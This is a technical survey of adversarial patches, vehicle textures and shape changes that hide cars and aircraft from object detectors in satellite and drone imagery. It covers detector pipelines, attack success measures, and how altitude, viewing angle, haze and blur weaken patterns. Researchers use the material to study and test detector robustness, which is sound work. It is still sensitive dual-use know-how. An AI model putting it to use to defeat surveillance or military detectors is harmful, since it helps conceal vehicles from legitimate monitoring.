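# Adversarial textures and 3D objects that fool object detectors in aerial and drone imagery

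## How detectors read overhead images and what an attacker can alter

An object detector is a model that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each box a class, such as "car", and a confidence score. Governments, companies and armed forces run detectors over photographs from satellites, aircraft and drones to monitor traffic, plan cities, respond to disasters and find military equipment, because there are too many images for people to inspect by hand. A colour pattern computed to fool a detector, called an adversarial pattern, can make it miss a vehicle in plain view. Researchers have laid such patterns on car roofs and on the ground beside cars, wrapped them over whole vehicles in simulation, and computed changes to a vehicle's shape for the same purpose.

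### From photograph to detections

Aerial photographs are usually too large to process in one go. In *Object Detection in Aerial Images*, Ding, Xue and colleagues (2021) cut satellite images of about 29,200 by 27,620 pixels into tiles of 1,024 by 1,024. They moved the cutting window 824 pixels at a time, so neighbouring tiles share a strip 200 pixels wide and a car on the edge of one tile appears whole in the next. Cars are tiny in aerial photographs. In *A Large Contextual Dataset for Classification, Detection and Counting of Cars*, Mundhenk, Konjevod and colleagues (2016) report that cars measure 24 to 48 pixels when each pixel covers 15 cm of ground.

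The detector turns each tile into many candidate boxes. YOLOv3, which was attacked in one of the first trials to photograph printed patterns from overhead, is a convenient example because its steps are easy to separate. It uses three grids, from coarse to fine, to catch objects of different sizes, and each grid cell outputs three boxes (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018, *YOLOv3*). For an image 256 pixels square, the grids have 8, 16 and 32 cells a side, which gives 4,032 candidate boxes, nearly all of them on empty ground.

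The detector describes each box with a short row of numbers. The first four set its position and size by shifting the centre within the grid cell and stretching or shrinking a preset box shape. The next is the objectness score, which estimates from 0 to 1 whether the box contains any object at all. The rest are class scores, one for each kind of object the model can detect. The original design, *You Only Look Once* (2015), calculates the final score for a class by multiplying the class probability by the confidence in the box. A box with a confidence of 0.9 and a "car" probability of 0.95 therefore scores about 0.86. If the confidence drops to 0.3, the score cannot exceed 0.3 whatever the class probability, which makes objectness an attractive target.

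The software then discards every box that scores below a threshold. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses an objectness threshold of 0.5, and *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) uses a confidence threshold of 0.4. Whoever runs the detector chooses the threshold, and raising it reduces false alarms but misses more objects. To hide a car, an attacker only has to lower its score below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, a car whose score drops from 0.9 to 0.45 disappears from the output, even though it still scores well above bare tarmac.

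Several of the surviving boxes will usually sit on the same car. To find the duplicates, the software measures how much two boxes overlap, using a ratio called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = shared area ÷ (area of box A + area of box B − shared area)

Suppose two boxes each measure 40 by 20 pixels, and one is shifted 10 pixels lengthwise from the other. They share 600 square pixels and together cover 1,000, so their IoU is 0.6. Non-maximum suppression, the usual way to remove duplicate boxes, keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the next-highest box left. Du and colleagues set the limit at 0.4, so the lower-scoring of these two boxes would be deleted. When a photograph has been cut into overlapping tiles, a car in the strip shared by two tiles is detected twice, so the software maps all boxes back to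 the full image before removing duplicates.

This procedure works less well on overhead images. Most things in a street-level photograph are upright, but from above a vehicle can point in any direction, and an upright box fits a slanted vehicle badly. If two 12-metre lorries are parked side by side at 45 degrees, with their centre lines 3.5 metres apart, their upright boxes have an IoU of about 0.4. Ding and colleagues used a limit of 0.3 for upright boxes, and at that limit the software would delete one of the two lorries. They therefore also marked every object with a rotated box that follows its own axis, which let them lower the limit to 0.1 for rotated boxes. Small objects are also hard to detect, and 77 per cent of the objects in their collection are between 10 and 50 pixels high. Drone images add further difficulties because the camera changes height and angle during a flight and its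 movement blurs the picture.

Other detectors produce their boxes differently. Faster R-CNN works in two stages, first proposing regions that may hold an object and then classifying and refining them. One-stage detectors, such as RetinaNet and the YOLO family, skip the proposals. Transformer-based detectors output a fixed set of predictions and learn to match one to each object, so they don't need non-maximum suppression to remove duplicate boxes. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, report that most convolutional detectors still depend on this step, but that their own model does not. A step that an attack exploits in one detector, such as objectness scoring in YOLOv3, may have no exact counterpart in another.

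Other detectors accept a written description of the target instead of a fixed list of classes. Those tested so far have done poorly on overhead images. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) ran three of them on aerial photographs of Utah. The three had an average precision, a combined score for missed and false detections, of 9 to 18 per cent. Detectors trained on overhead images from elsewhere reached 50 to 71 per cent on the same photographs. The attacks on aerial detectors described below all target models trained on overhead images.

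### Why the attacker has to change the scene

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too slight for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel an object with high confidence. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018) give the standard definition in *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*. Let f be the classifier, x an image and r a change to its pixels. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong label, so f(x + r) ≠ f(x). In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong label ℓ, so f(x + r) = ℓ. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest r that produces ℓ while keeping every pixel within its valid brightness range.

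Engineers train a network by adjusting its internal weights to reduce its errors on a fixed set of images. An attacker finds r in a similar way, but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. The attacker computes how the output would respond if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker, changes the pixels' brightness slightly in the direction that helps the attack, and repeats.

All of this assumes that the attacker can edit the image file after the camera has taken the picture. A person on the ground who wants to hide a car from a satellite or drone has no such access, and anyone who did could simply erase the car. The person on the ground can only change the scene before the camera photographs it, for example by adding a printed pattern. Distance, viewing angle, haze, sunlight and the camera's own limits then affect how the pattern appears in the image. Czaja and colleagues write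 this sensing process as a function t, so the detector receives t(r), laid over the photographed scene, rather than the original pattern r. A printed sheet covers what is beneath it, whereas the classic digital attack makes faint changes across the whole picture.

Overhead imagery limits the attacker further. A single satellite image can span 11 km, which is too much ground to recolour, so the attacker can change only a few small areas, using colours that a printer or paint can produce. The same fixed pattern also has to work on every pass, even though a satellite may return only after several days, when leaves, snow or shadows may have altered the surroundings. However, satellites mostly look close to straight down from a nearly constant distance, so their likely views are easier to predict than those of a car driving past a road sign.

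Early researchers disagreed about whether any adversarial pattern could keep working under real viewing conditions. One group concluded that adversarial examples posed no real-world danger to self-driving cars, because patterns computed for one viewpoint stopped working from others. Anish Athalye and colleagues then showed that these patterns failed because they were computed for a single view. If the attacker optimises a pattern's average effect over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions, it can keep working across them. Nearly all later physical attacks build on that idea, and their quality depends on how well the simulated conditions match the real ones.

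### The choices that define an attack

Security researchers describe an attack by its threat model, meaning what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on three-dimensional scenes, separates misclassification, where the model gives an object the wrong label, from misdetection, where it finds nothing, puts the box in the wrong place, draws duplicates or reports an object where there is only background. One group attempted misclassification with patches intended to get naval vessels labelled as civilian ships, but the usual goal in aerial work is to hide the object. Adhikari and colleagues explain that a detector filters drone footage first and a human operator checks only the images it flags, so the operator never sees an aircraft that the detector misses. By this reasoning the pattern can be garish, but the reasoning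 fails if people also look through the unflagged images.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the detector's complete design and weights, and sometimes its training data. Du and colleagues assume this level of access, arguing that many detectors derive from openly published code and that a defender should want to know the worst case. A black-box attacker must guess at the detector's internals or learn about them by sending it images and observing its outputs. Someone hiding a vehicle from an unknown drone can seldom send its detector test images. The practical approach is to compute the pattern against one or more known detectors and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works against a detector it was not computed against.

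The attacker must also choose where to make the change. A patch is an adversarial pattern on a flat, bounded area, such as a car roof or the ground around the car. A patch on the ground leaves the vehicle untouched but protects it only while it is parked there. An adversarial texture covers the whole surface of a three-dimensional object. The attacker can also alter the vehicle's shape or attach an object to it. To compute textures and shapes, researchers model the vehicle as a mesh of connected points and flat faces. They then use a differentiable renderer, which draws the mesh as an image and can calculate how each pixel would change if the texture or shape changed. Of the 24 attack papers surveyed by Hull and colleagues, 15 altered textures, 7 altered geometry, and a few changed an object's pose or the lighting instead.

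Designs with fewer constraints during optimization tend to be harder to put on a real vehicle. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues, 2024) rates designs by production cost, difficulty of installation and how much they interfere with using the vehicle. A detailed full-body texture requires a vinyl-wrap printer and trained fitters, and nobody can drive the car if the texture covers the windows.

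Researchers test these attacks digitally, in simulation or physically. In a digital test, they paste the pattern into existing photographs, usually with random changes of size, rotation and brightness. This is cheap and allows thousands of trials, but it omits many real-world effects. Czaja and colleagues, for example, treated the ground as flat and assigned every pixel wholly to the patch or wholly to the scene, whereas a real camera blends the two along the edges. In a simulated test, researchers render the vehicle in a three-dimensional scene, with shading and perspective. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues computed their designs in a fast differentiable renderer and then tested them in Blender, which is slower but models light more faithfully. They rendered each test scene twice, changing only the texture or shape of the vehicles and keeping the background, light, camera and vehicle positions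 the same, which gave a cleaner comparison than is possible outdoors. In a physical test, researchers make the pattern and photograph it, which includes the effects the other tests omit, though usually with few vehicles and in few places.

### The image collections

Four public collections supply most of the overhead images in this account:

- COWC (Cars Overhead with Context), from Mundhenk and colleagues, has 32,716 cars from six places in North America, Germany and New Zealand, at 15 cm per pixel, each marked by a dot at its centre.
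- DOTA, in the 2021 version by Ding and colleagues, has 11,268 satellite and aerial images with about 1.8 million objects in 18 classes, marked by rotated boxes.
- VisDrone, described by Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Detection and Tracking Meet Drones Challenge*, has 10,209 photographs and 263 video clips taken by drones over 14 Chinese cities, with ten classes of object.
- LINZ, named after the mapping agency Land Information New Zealand, consists of aerial photographs of Selwyn from 2012 at 12.5 cm per pixel, in which Fang and colleagues marked the vehicles by hand.

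### From classified scenes to whole vehicles

Adversarial research on overhead images began with classification. In 2018, Czaja and colleagues published what they believed to be the first study of adversarial examples for satellite images in visible light. They attacked a classifier that assigns a whole image to one of 63 types of building or land use, digitally adding adversarial patches to series of images of the same place at different times.

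In 2020, Adhikari and colleagues, a largely Dutch team that included defence ministry staff, attacked the detector YOLOv2, the predecessor of the model described above. They digitally pasted patches onto and beside aircraft in DOTA images but did not print any. Du and colleagues, in Adelaide, printed patches and photographed them with real cars from a drone and from a tall building. Their work was posted in 2021 and presented at a conference in 2022.

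Meanwhile, researchers working on self-driving cars had started to cover entire vehicles with adversarial textures designed for street-level cameras. In 2024, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory applied the approach to overhead images and computed changes in shape as well as texture. They moved away from small patches because a patch one metre wide is only eight pixels across in the LINZ photographs, which have a resolution of 12.5 cm per pixel.

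## How attack success is measured

Published success rates for attacks on aerial detectors are not directly comparable. Some researchers count the vehicles that disappear from the detector's output, some measure how far its confidence scores fall, and others score all of its predicted boxes together. Even researchers who use the same name for a measure may divide by different totals, set different thresholds or select different vehicles.

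### Counting missed vehicles

Suppose a set of aerial photographs shows 100 cars, and the detector finds 80 of them. With a pattern on every car, it misses 40 of those 80 but finds 4 others that it had missed before, so it now finds 44. With a plain panel of the same size on every car instead, it misses 20 of the original 80. Researchers could report this one test in at least five ways:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
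|---|---|---|
| Disappearance rate | cars missed with the pattern ÷ all cars = 56 ÷ 100 | 56% |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | cars newly missed ÷ cars found without the pattern = 40 ÷ 80 | 50% |
| Effective attack success rate (EASR) | (cars newly missed − cars newly found) ÷ cars found without the pattern = (40 − 4) ÷ 80 | 45% |
| Attack gain | share of all cars missed with the pattern − share missed without it = 56% − 20% | 36 points |
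| Net attack success | ASR of the pattern − ASR of the plain panel = 50% − 25% | 25 points |

*Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) uses the disappearance rate, which in this example includes the 16 cars that the detector missed both with and without the pattern. A poor detector therefore has a high disappearance rate even without a pattern, 20 per cent in this example. ASR leaves out the cars that the detector missed without the pattern, since an attack cannot hide them any further. However, *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) defines ASR as the share of images, not objects, on which the attack succeeds. The two shares can differ widely when one aerial photograph holds dozens of cars.

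Yeghiazaryan and colleagues introduced EASR because a pattern can also make vehicles easier to detect. A bold design may make a dull car stand out, and any change will push some borderline scores above the threshold and others below it. If a useless pattern made the detector lose five cars and gain five, ASR would count five successes, while EASR would be zero. Calculating EASR requires matching pairs of images, which the team had because they rendered every scene twice.

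*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026), a study of patches on objects such as road signs, uses attack gain because a model can fail on a difficult view even without a patch. Subtracting that failure rate leaves the extra failures that the patch causes. In the example, attack gain and EASR both use the net loss of 36 cars, but attack gain divides it by all 100 cars, while EASR divides it by the 80 that the detector found at first.

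### Grading all the boxes together

Average precision (AP) is the usual grade for a detector, and many attack studies report how far it drops. It combines two quantities:

precision = correct boxes ÷ all boxes drawn

recall = real cars found ÷ all real cars

Lowering the detection threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. AP is the area under the curve of precision p against recall r as the threshold falls:

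AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

AP drop = AP without the pattern − AP with the pattern

A detector with several classes has one AP for each, and their mean is called mAP.

AP depends on the order of the scores, not their size. Suppose a pattern cuts every car's score from 0.9 to 0.45, and every false alarm scores below 0.45. The cars still rank above the false alarms, so AP does not change, but an operator using a threshold of 0.5 would get no car detections. AP can also fall while every car is still detected, if the detector draws extra boxes on the pattern.

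Yeghiazaryan and colleagues scored the same tests by both EASR and AP drop. Their unrestricted full-body texture worked better in the fast renderer used to compute it than in Blender when scored by EASR, but better in Blender when scored by AP drop. The significance of an AP drop also depends on the detector's starting AP, because a 50-point drop takes a detector that starts at 50 per cent to zero but leaves one that starts at 100 per cent with half its score.

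### Measuring the fall in score

Du and colleagues considered AP and ASR poorly suited to their experiments, and devised three measures based on the objectness score. For digital tests they used the average objectness reduction rate (AORR). If s is a car's score without the pattern and s′ its score with it, then:

AORR = average of (s − s′) ÷ s over all cars detected without the pattern

When the detector no longer found a car at its normal threshold, they obtained s′ by lowering the threshold almost to zero and taking the highest-scoring box that still overlapped the car's original box.

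For filmed tests they used the objectness score ratio (OSR) and the normalised detection rate (NDR), where τ is the detection threshold:

OSR = mean score in frames with the pattern ÷ mean score in frames without it

NDR = share of frames with the pattern that score at least τ ÷ share of frames without it that score at least τ

A stronger attack gives a higher AORR but a lower OSR and NDR. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, explain why outdoor tests need a ratio of averages. A digitally pasted patch leaves the rest of the image unchanged, so each car can be compared with and without the patch in the same scene. Outdoors, the light, the camera and the car all shift between videos, so no frame has an exact counterpart. The fairness of OSR therefore depends on how closely the two sets of footage match. If the camera films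 the patched car mostly in shade and the bare car mostly in sun, the ratio includes the effect of the shade.

A detector can still find an object whose score has fallen sharply. If a car's score falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the reduction is (0.9 − 0.6) ÷ 0.9, or one third, but at a threshold of 0.5 the detector still finds the car. If the same fall occurred in every frame of a video, OSR would be 0.67 and NDR would be 1, meaning no loss of detections. At a threshold of 0.7, NDR would be 0. An AORR of 33 per cent could therefore mean that every car lost a third of its score and was still detected, or that a third of the cars lost their whole score and went undetected while the rest were unaffected.

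The choice of measure can reverse a study's conclusion. Woo and Lee optimised patches with and without simulated rain, fog and other weather, for three placements on or around a car, and tested each patch on ordinary and weather-altered images. The patches optimised without weather were stronger in all six comparisons by AORR, but weaker in all six by mAP. One roof patch reduced mAP on the ordinary images to 4.1 per cent, the lowest of any patch, but its AORR of 53.8 per cent was the smallest among the optimised patches. Woo and Lee treated AORR as the main measure because it tracks the quantity that the optimisation reduces, whereas mAP also responds to shifted boxes and to the removal of duplicates. They therefore concluded that weather simulation did not help. AORR is a good check on the optimisation, but a weaker guide to whether an operator would miss the car.

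### Comparing with an ordinary pattern

Anything laid on a car roof covers part of the car, so it may hide the car from a detector even if its pattern has not been optimised. Researchers therefore test a control, an ordinary design of the same size in the same position. When Du and colleagues pasted random coloured patches into their images, the patches reduced objectness by 22 to 51 per cent, depending on the scene and placement. But in their filmed tests, they compared optimised patches only with cars without patches.

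Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, define net attack success by subtracting the control's ASR:

net attack success = ASR of the optimised pattern − ASR of the control

One study rendered decals on vehicles in a simulated city and tested four detectors. The unoptimised decal achieved between about a third and nine tenths of the optimised decal's raw success rate. In the most extreme case, the optimised decal hid 5.3 per cent of the vehicles and the unoptimised one hid 4.9 per cent, so the net success was 0.4 percentage points.

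In their data, net attack success also depends heavily on which control is subtracted. Against one model that marks vehicles pixel by pixel instead of drawing boxes, the optimised decal had an ASR of 12.7 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for the ordinary decal and 8.2 per cent for a plain grey square of the same size. Net attack success is therefore 12.6 points if the ordinary decal is the control, but 4.5 if the grey square is. The control also has to go through the same test as the attack. A random texture of coloured squares that Yeghiazaryan and colleagues used had an EASR of 3 per cent in their fast renderer and 20 per cent in Blender. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, argue that a useful patch should do better than print-outs of other objects or textures, since those are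 cheaper and need no knowledge of the detector.

Subtraction can also make an attack look too weak. If the plain panel hid 60 of the 80 cars, even a perfect pattern could gain only 25 points. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) avoids this with conditional ASR, which counts only images in which the model still finds the target under a grey square and measures the share that the pattern then defeats. With the figures in the table, the panel hides 20 cars and leaves 60 visible. If the pattern hides the same 20 cars and 20 of the visible ones, conditional ASR is 20 ÷ 60, or 33 per cent. If it hides 40 of the visible cars and none of the other 20, conditional ASR is 67 per cent. Net attack success is 25 points in both cases, because it does not depend on which cars disappeared.

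### Thresholds and the choice of vehicles

Researchers often use their software's default confidence threshold. *APRICOT* (2019), a collection of photographs of printed patches, and *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* both use 0.3, the default in their toolkits. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues set a separate threshold for each detector, including 0.60 for one YOLOv5 model and 0.87 for one Faster R-CNN model. A car whose score fell from 0.9 to 0.7 would count as hidden from the Faster R-CNN model but not from the YOLOv5 model.

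Many attacks may succeed only by a small margin. Shrestha and colleagues show three vehicles that their decals hid from a detector with a threshold of 0.5. The decals lowered the vehicles' scores from a range of 0.57 to 0.90 to a range of 0.42 to 0.49, so an operator who lowered the threshold to 0.4 would have detected all three, but with more false alarms. Plotting the result across a range of thresholds, as Du and colleagues did with NDR, shows how much an attack's success depends on the threshold.

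A box must also overlap the real object by some minimum to count as a detection, and this minimum can matter as much as the confidence threshold. Liang and colleagues, who tested patches digitally placed on people, required an overlap (IoU) of 0.5 in their main results. Raising the minimum to 0.9 increased conditional ASR against one model from 20 to 96 per cent. The model still drew boxes, but fewer of them were accurate enough to count.

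Attack success figures depend partly on which vehicles are counted. Shrestha and colleagues call a vehicle attackable if the model finds it in the clean image, and treat ASR as undefined, not zero, when a model finds none. Their highest net attack success, about 60 points, was against a pixel-marking model that found only 27 per cent of the vehicles in the clean images. They also included only vehicles with at least 900 visible pixels. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers about 520 pixels at the resolution of the LINZ photographs, so it would have been excluded. *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector* (2022) reports ASR separately for small, medium and large objects, so readers can at least see how results differ by size.

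The overall success rate also depends on how many of the test images come from each distance and angle. Yuan and Zhang photographed printed patches from many positions and found an overall success rate of 45 per cent, but the rate within separate bands of distance and angle ranged from 0.2 to 67 per cent. Taking more photographs from the positions where the patches worked best would have raised the overall rate without any change to the patches.

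### Many frames, few vehicles

Video produces large samples quickly, but successive frames show the same car, patch and light from almost the same position, so each frame adds little information to the one before. Du and colleagues analysed 4,699 frames with patches at one of their two locations, which is about three minutes of footage at 25 frames a second, and they used three cars in the whole experiment.

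A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent observations such a sample is worth. If n is the total number of frames, m the number for each vehicle, and ρ the correlation between results for the same vehicle, then:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If a test uses 1,000 frames of each of three cars, and results from frames of the same car have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 frames provide about as much information as six independent observations. Filming the same cars for longer adds little information, and only testing more vehicles can show whether the result holds for others. Hartnett and colleagues, for instance, recorded 22 video sequences, all of the same Jeep.

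Shrestha and colleagues had 2,534 test images but only three test vehicles, a box truck and two pickups, so they estimated uncertainty by resampling vehicles instead of images. They repeatedly drew three vehicles at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the result each time. One draw in nine contains the same vehicle three times (3 × (1/3)³ = 1/9), so a 95 per cent confidence interval can exclude zero only if the attack works on each vehicle separately. An interval that includes zero is weak evidence that an attack does nothing, because the test could easily miss a real effect.

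Even a test with no successes leaves room for a real effect. If an attack fails in all n independent trials, the highest success rate still compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence is:

maximum rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Shrestha and colleagues applied this to 21 pairs of photographs of printed decals on model vehicles and obtained a maximum of 13.3 per cent. But the pairs were taken from only seven camera positions, under different lighting. If each position counts as one trial, the maximum rises to about 35 per cent.

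Testing one pattern gives a sample of one, because rerunning the optimisation from a different random start produces a different pattern. The same team compared two sets of printing colours, and in a single run one set did better against all six segmentation models with a fixed list of classes. After three runs for each set, the advantage was clear for only three of the six models. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so an exact two-sided test cannot give a p-value below 0.10, however large the difference.

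## What altitude and viewing angle do to a pattern

An overhead camera records a car roof in very few pixels. The number depends on the altitude, the lens and the viewing angle. Any detail in the pattern much smaller than the area one pixel covers is lost before the image reaches the detector.

### How much ground one pixel covers

Surveyors call the width of ground that one pixel covers the ground sample distance. In a camera pointing straight down, two similar triangles meet at the lens. The strip of ground and the altitude form one, and the pixel and the focal length form the other. With altitude H, pixel width p and focal length f, the ground sample distance g is:

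g = H × p ÷ f

Shrestha and colleagues used a simulated drone camera for their decals, with pixels 4.82 micrometres wide and a focal length of 3.43 mm, close to that of a common consumer drone. Its resolution is 2.8 cm per pixel at 20 metres, 5.6 cm at 40 metres (40 × 0.00000482 ÷ 0.00343 = 0.056 m) and 17 cm at 120 metres. A longer lens offsets greater height, so altitudes from two studies are comparable only if the cameras are similar.

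A panel 2 metres wide spans about 36 pixels in an image with 5.6 cm pixels and 16 in the LINZ photographs, which have 12.5 cm pixels. It spans about 7 in xView, a collection of satellite images with 30 cm pixels. Hartnett and colleagues attacked a detector trained on xView, but the sheet they printed was 4 feet (1.2 metres) wide and would span only 4 pixels in an xView image.

Some detection software discards more detail by shrinking each photograph to a standard size instead of cutting it into tiles. If a frame 1,920 pixels wide shrinks to 640, the effective ground sample distance triples, and a panel that was 36 pixels across in the photograph is 12 pixels across in the image the detector processes.

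### The band limit

Optimised patterns usually contain much more detail than the camera can record. Shrestha and colleagues computed their decals as grids of 256 by 256 coloured elements on a panel 2 metres wide. If a pattern has R elements across s metres, the number of elements that fit across one pixel is:

ρ = R × g ÷ s

At 5.6 cm per pixel, ρ is 256 × 0.056 ÷ 2, or about 7. Each pixel therefore covers a block of roughly 50 elements and records something close to their average colour. A fine chequerboard of black and white elements would appear as plain grey. This ceiling on detail is the band limit, and it tightens quickly as the pixels grow:

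| Ground sample distance | Example | Panel width in pixels | Elements across one pixel | Colour values recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 cm | simulated drone camera at 20 m | 71 | 3.6 | 15,000 |
| 5.6 cm | same camera at 40 m | 36 | 7.2 | 3,800 |
| 12.5 cm | LINZ aerial photographs | 16 | 16 | 770 |
| 30 cm | xView satellite images | 7 | 38 | 130 |

The last column counts three values (red, green and blue) for each pixel on the panel. The original design has 196,608 such values, and the satellite records fewer than one for every thousand of them. Repeating details need even more room, because a dark stripe and a light stripe must together span at least two pixels to remain distinct. In a satellite image with 30 cm pixels, each pair must be at least 60 cm wide, so at most three pairs fit on the panel.

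A coarse pattern can still work. Shrestha and colleagues compared decals with only 1,386 adjustable values, about a third of what the camera records at 40 metres. These decals clearly outperformed an ordinary decal against several models that mark vehicles pixel by pixel. During optimisation, the team repeatedly blurred the pattern to match a pixel size of 5.6 cm, so that the optimisation would not rely on detail the camera would lose.

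A pattern can also fail because it appears at the wrong size, even if the camera records it sharply. Hartnett and colleagues optimised patches 160 pixels wide, or 48 metres on the ground, using xView images. Their printed sheet was about 40 times smaller. In a digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5 per cent of its width removed its effect, and so did shrinking the image around it. Randomly varying the scale while optimising one patch did not help. They suspect that scale was the main reason their printed patches failed, though they could not test this directly.

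*Patch Attack Invariance* (2021), a study of how a patch's position in three dimensions affects its success, found a clearer benefit from training at several distances. Patches trained at a single camera distance had an average success score of 0.31, compared with 0.67 for those trained at distances from 4 to 10 units. Even within the range of distances used in training, patches worked better when they appeared larger.

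### Slanted views

The nadir angle, θ, is the angle between the camera's line of sight and straight down. As it increases, a flat roof looks shorter along the direction of view, an effect called foreshortening:

apparent length = true length × cos θ

When a camera views a flat, horizontal pattern at an angle, the pattern's apparent length along the line of sight is multiplied by the cosine of the angle from vertical. The cosine is 1.00 directly overhead, 0.87 at 30 degrees, 0.50 at 60 and 0.34 at 70. The width across the line of sight doesn't change, so a square pattern looks squashed.

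A drone that keeps its altitude is also farther from a vehicle that it views at a slant. The distance grows to H ÷ cos θ, which makes the panel look smaller in both directions. Together, the two effects give:

pixels on the panel = (s ÷ g)² × cos³ θ

Here g is the ground sample distance when the camera is directly overhead. From an altitude of 40 metres, the 2-metre panel covers about 1,280 pixels when seen from directly above, 830 at 30 degrees from vertical, 160 at 60 degrees and 51 at 70 degrees, where it measures roughly 12 pixels by 4. Tilting the view also exposes the vehicle's sides, which a roof pattern does not disguise.

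Shrestha and colleagues rendered their three test vehicles at nadir angles from 0 to 70 degrees. Against one model that marks vehicles pixel by pixel, the optimised decal's attack success rate was 29 per cent within 10 degrees of vertical, 17 per cent between 20 and 30 degrees, 4 per cent between 40 and 50, and zero beyond 60. An ordinary decal's rate stayed near zero at every angle, so the decline shows the optimised pattern losing its effect. However, the team had optimised the decal only on views within 8 degrees of vertical, so some of the decline may come from using views outside that range and not from the loss of pixels.

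Attack success against the four box-drawing detectors showed no clear trend with viewing angle, staying between 0 and 11 per cent. Against the detector used in the optimisation, the optimised decals succeeded 3.2 per cent of the time at 15 degrees and 5.5 per cent at 65 degrees, compared with 2.6 and 5.4 per cent for ordinary decals. These rates were so low that the test could hardly have shown a decline.

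Overhead views also help the attacker in some ways. A car's roof is flat and usually unobstructed from above, whereas other traffic can block the car's sides. Small changes of angle matter little near the vertical, since a tilt of 10 degrees shortens the pattern by only 1.5 per cent. Within that range, the pattern mostly rotates and changes size.

### Haze, light, movement and compression

Haze mixes light from the air with light from the ground, which brings the pattern's colours closer together. A standard approximation for the contrast that remains at distance d, when visibility is V, is:

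remaining contrast = e^(−3.9 × d ÷ V)

With 10 km visibility, haze removes about 5 per cent of a pattern's contrast as seen from a drone 120 metres directly overhead. With 1 km visibility it removes 37 per cent, or about 75 per cent at a nadir angle of 70 degrees, where the light travels 350 metres. Haze is therefore a minor problem for a low drone in clear air, but a serious one in mist or at a large nadir angle. Light reaching a satellite always passes through the whole atmosphere.

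Bad weather hides cars from detectors even without a pattern. In Woo and Lee's weather simulations, the detector's mAP on cars without patches fell from 56 to 34 per cent. Patches optimised without weather also became slightly weaker, with their AORR falling by 5 to 8.5 percentage points depending on where they lay.

Sunlight and shade change the brightness of the whole pattern, which is fairly easy to allow for in advance. A shadow across only part of the roof is harder to predict because it adds a strong edge to the pattern. Glare can wash out the printed colours altogether. Hartnett and colleagues saw strong glare on their Jeep in the Mojave Desert, and the moving vehicle also raised dust and passed under trees. In the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, which had constant clear weather, lighting mattered less than geometry. Their decal succeeded in 17 per cent of morning views, 12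 per cent at midday and 11 per cent in the evening, against the same model as in the angle test.

Movement smears the image while the shutter is open:

blur in pixels = relative speed × exposure time ÷ g

A drone passing a parked car at 15 metres per second moves 3 cm during a 1/500-second exposure, or about half a pixel at 5.6 cm per pixel. During a 1/100-second exposure it moves 15 cm, or 2.7 pixels, which is enough to blend neighbouring patches of colour. The simulated images had no motion blur because the researchers placed the camera at fixed points.

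Compression removes further detail when the camera saves or transmits the picture. Common formats discard faint, fine variations in brightness and often store colour at half the resolution of brightness. A panel 36 pixels wide may have only 18 colour samples across it, so a pattern that depends on small differences in hue loses more detail than a pattern of light and dark areas.

Tests on scale models reproduce the geometry of altitude but leave out most other effects of photographing from the air. If an object and its distance from the camera shrink by the same factor, the object still covers the same number of pixels. But a short distance adds almost no haze, and a stationary camera adds no motion blur. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022) photographed model aircraft this way from several angles and distances, and reported that their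 patches remained effective on most of them.

### Measurements at different altitudes

*EVD4UAV* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a collection of 6,284 drone photographs for studying how altitude affects attacks. The photographs, taken almost vertically from 50, 70 and 90 metres, show 90,886 vehicles in California and Ohio. The researchers trained three detectors on half of the collection, then digitally pasted a square patch onto the centre of every vehicle in the test images. They optimised one patch for each detector, using full knowledge of the model, and used a patch of random noise as the control.

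The table gives mAP in per cent, with a minimum overlap of 0.5, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Detector | Patch | 50 m | 70 m | 90 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Random noise | 93 | 94 | 94 |
| Faster R-CNN | Optimised | 17 | 29 | 51 |
| DETR | Random noise | 94 | 92 | 90 |
| DETR | Optimised | 51 | 74 | 87 |
| YOLOv8 | Random noise | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| YOLOv8 | Optimised | 34 | 10 | 75 |

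All three attacks were weakest at 90 metres, and the one on DETR, a transformer-based detector, had almost no effect there. The YOLOv8 patch worked best at 70 metres, so the decline was not always steady. At 50 metres, that patch also cut the mAP of the other two detectors, to 51 per cent for Faster R-CNN and 31 per cent for DETR. At 90 metres, their scores were 92 and 86 per cent.

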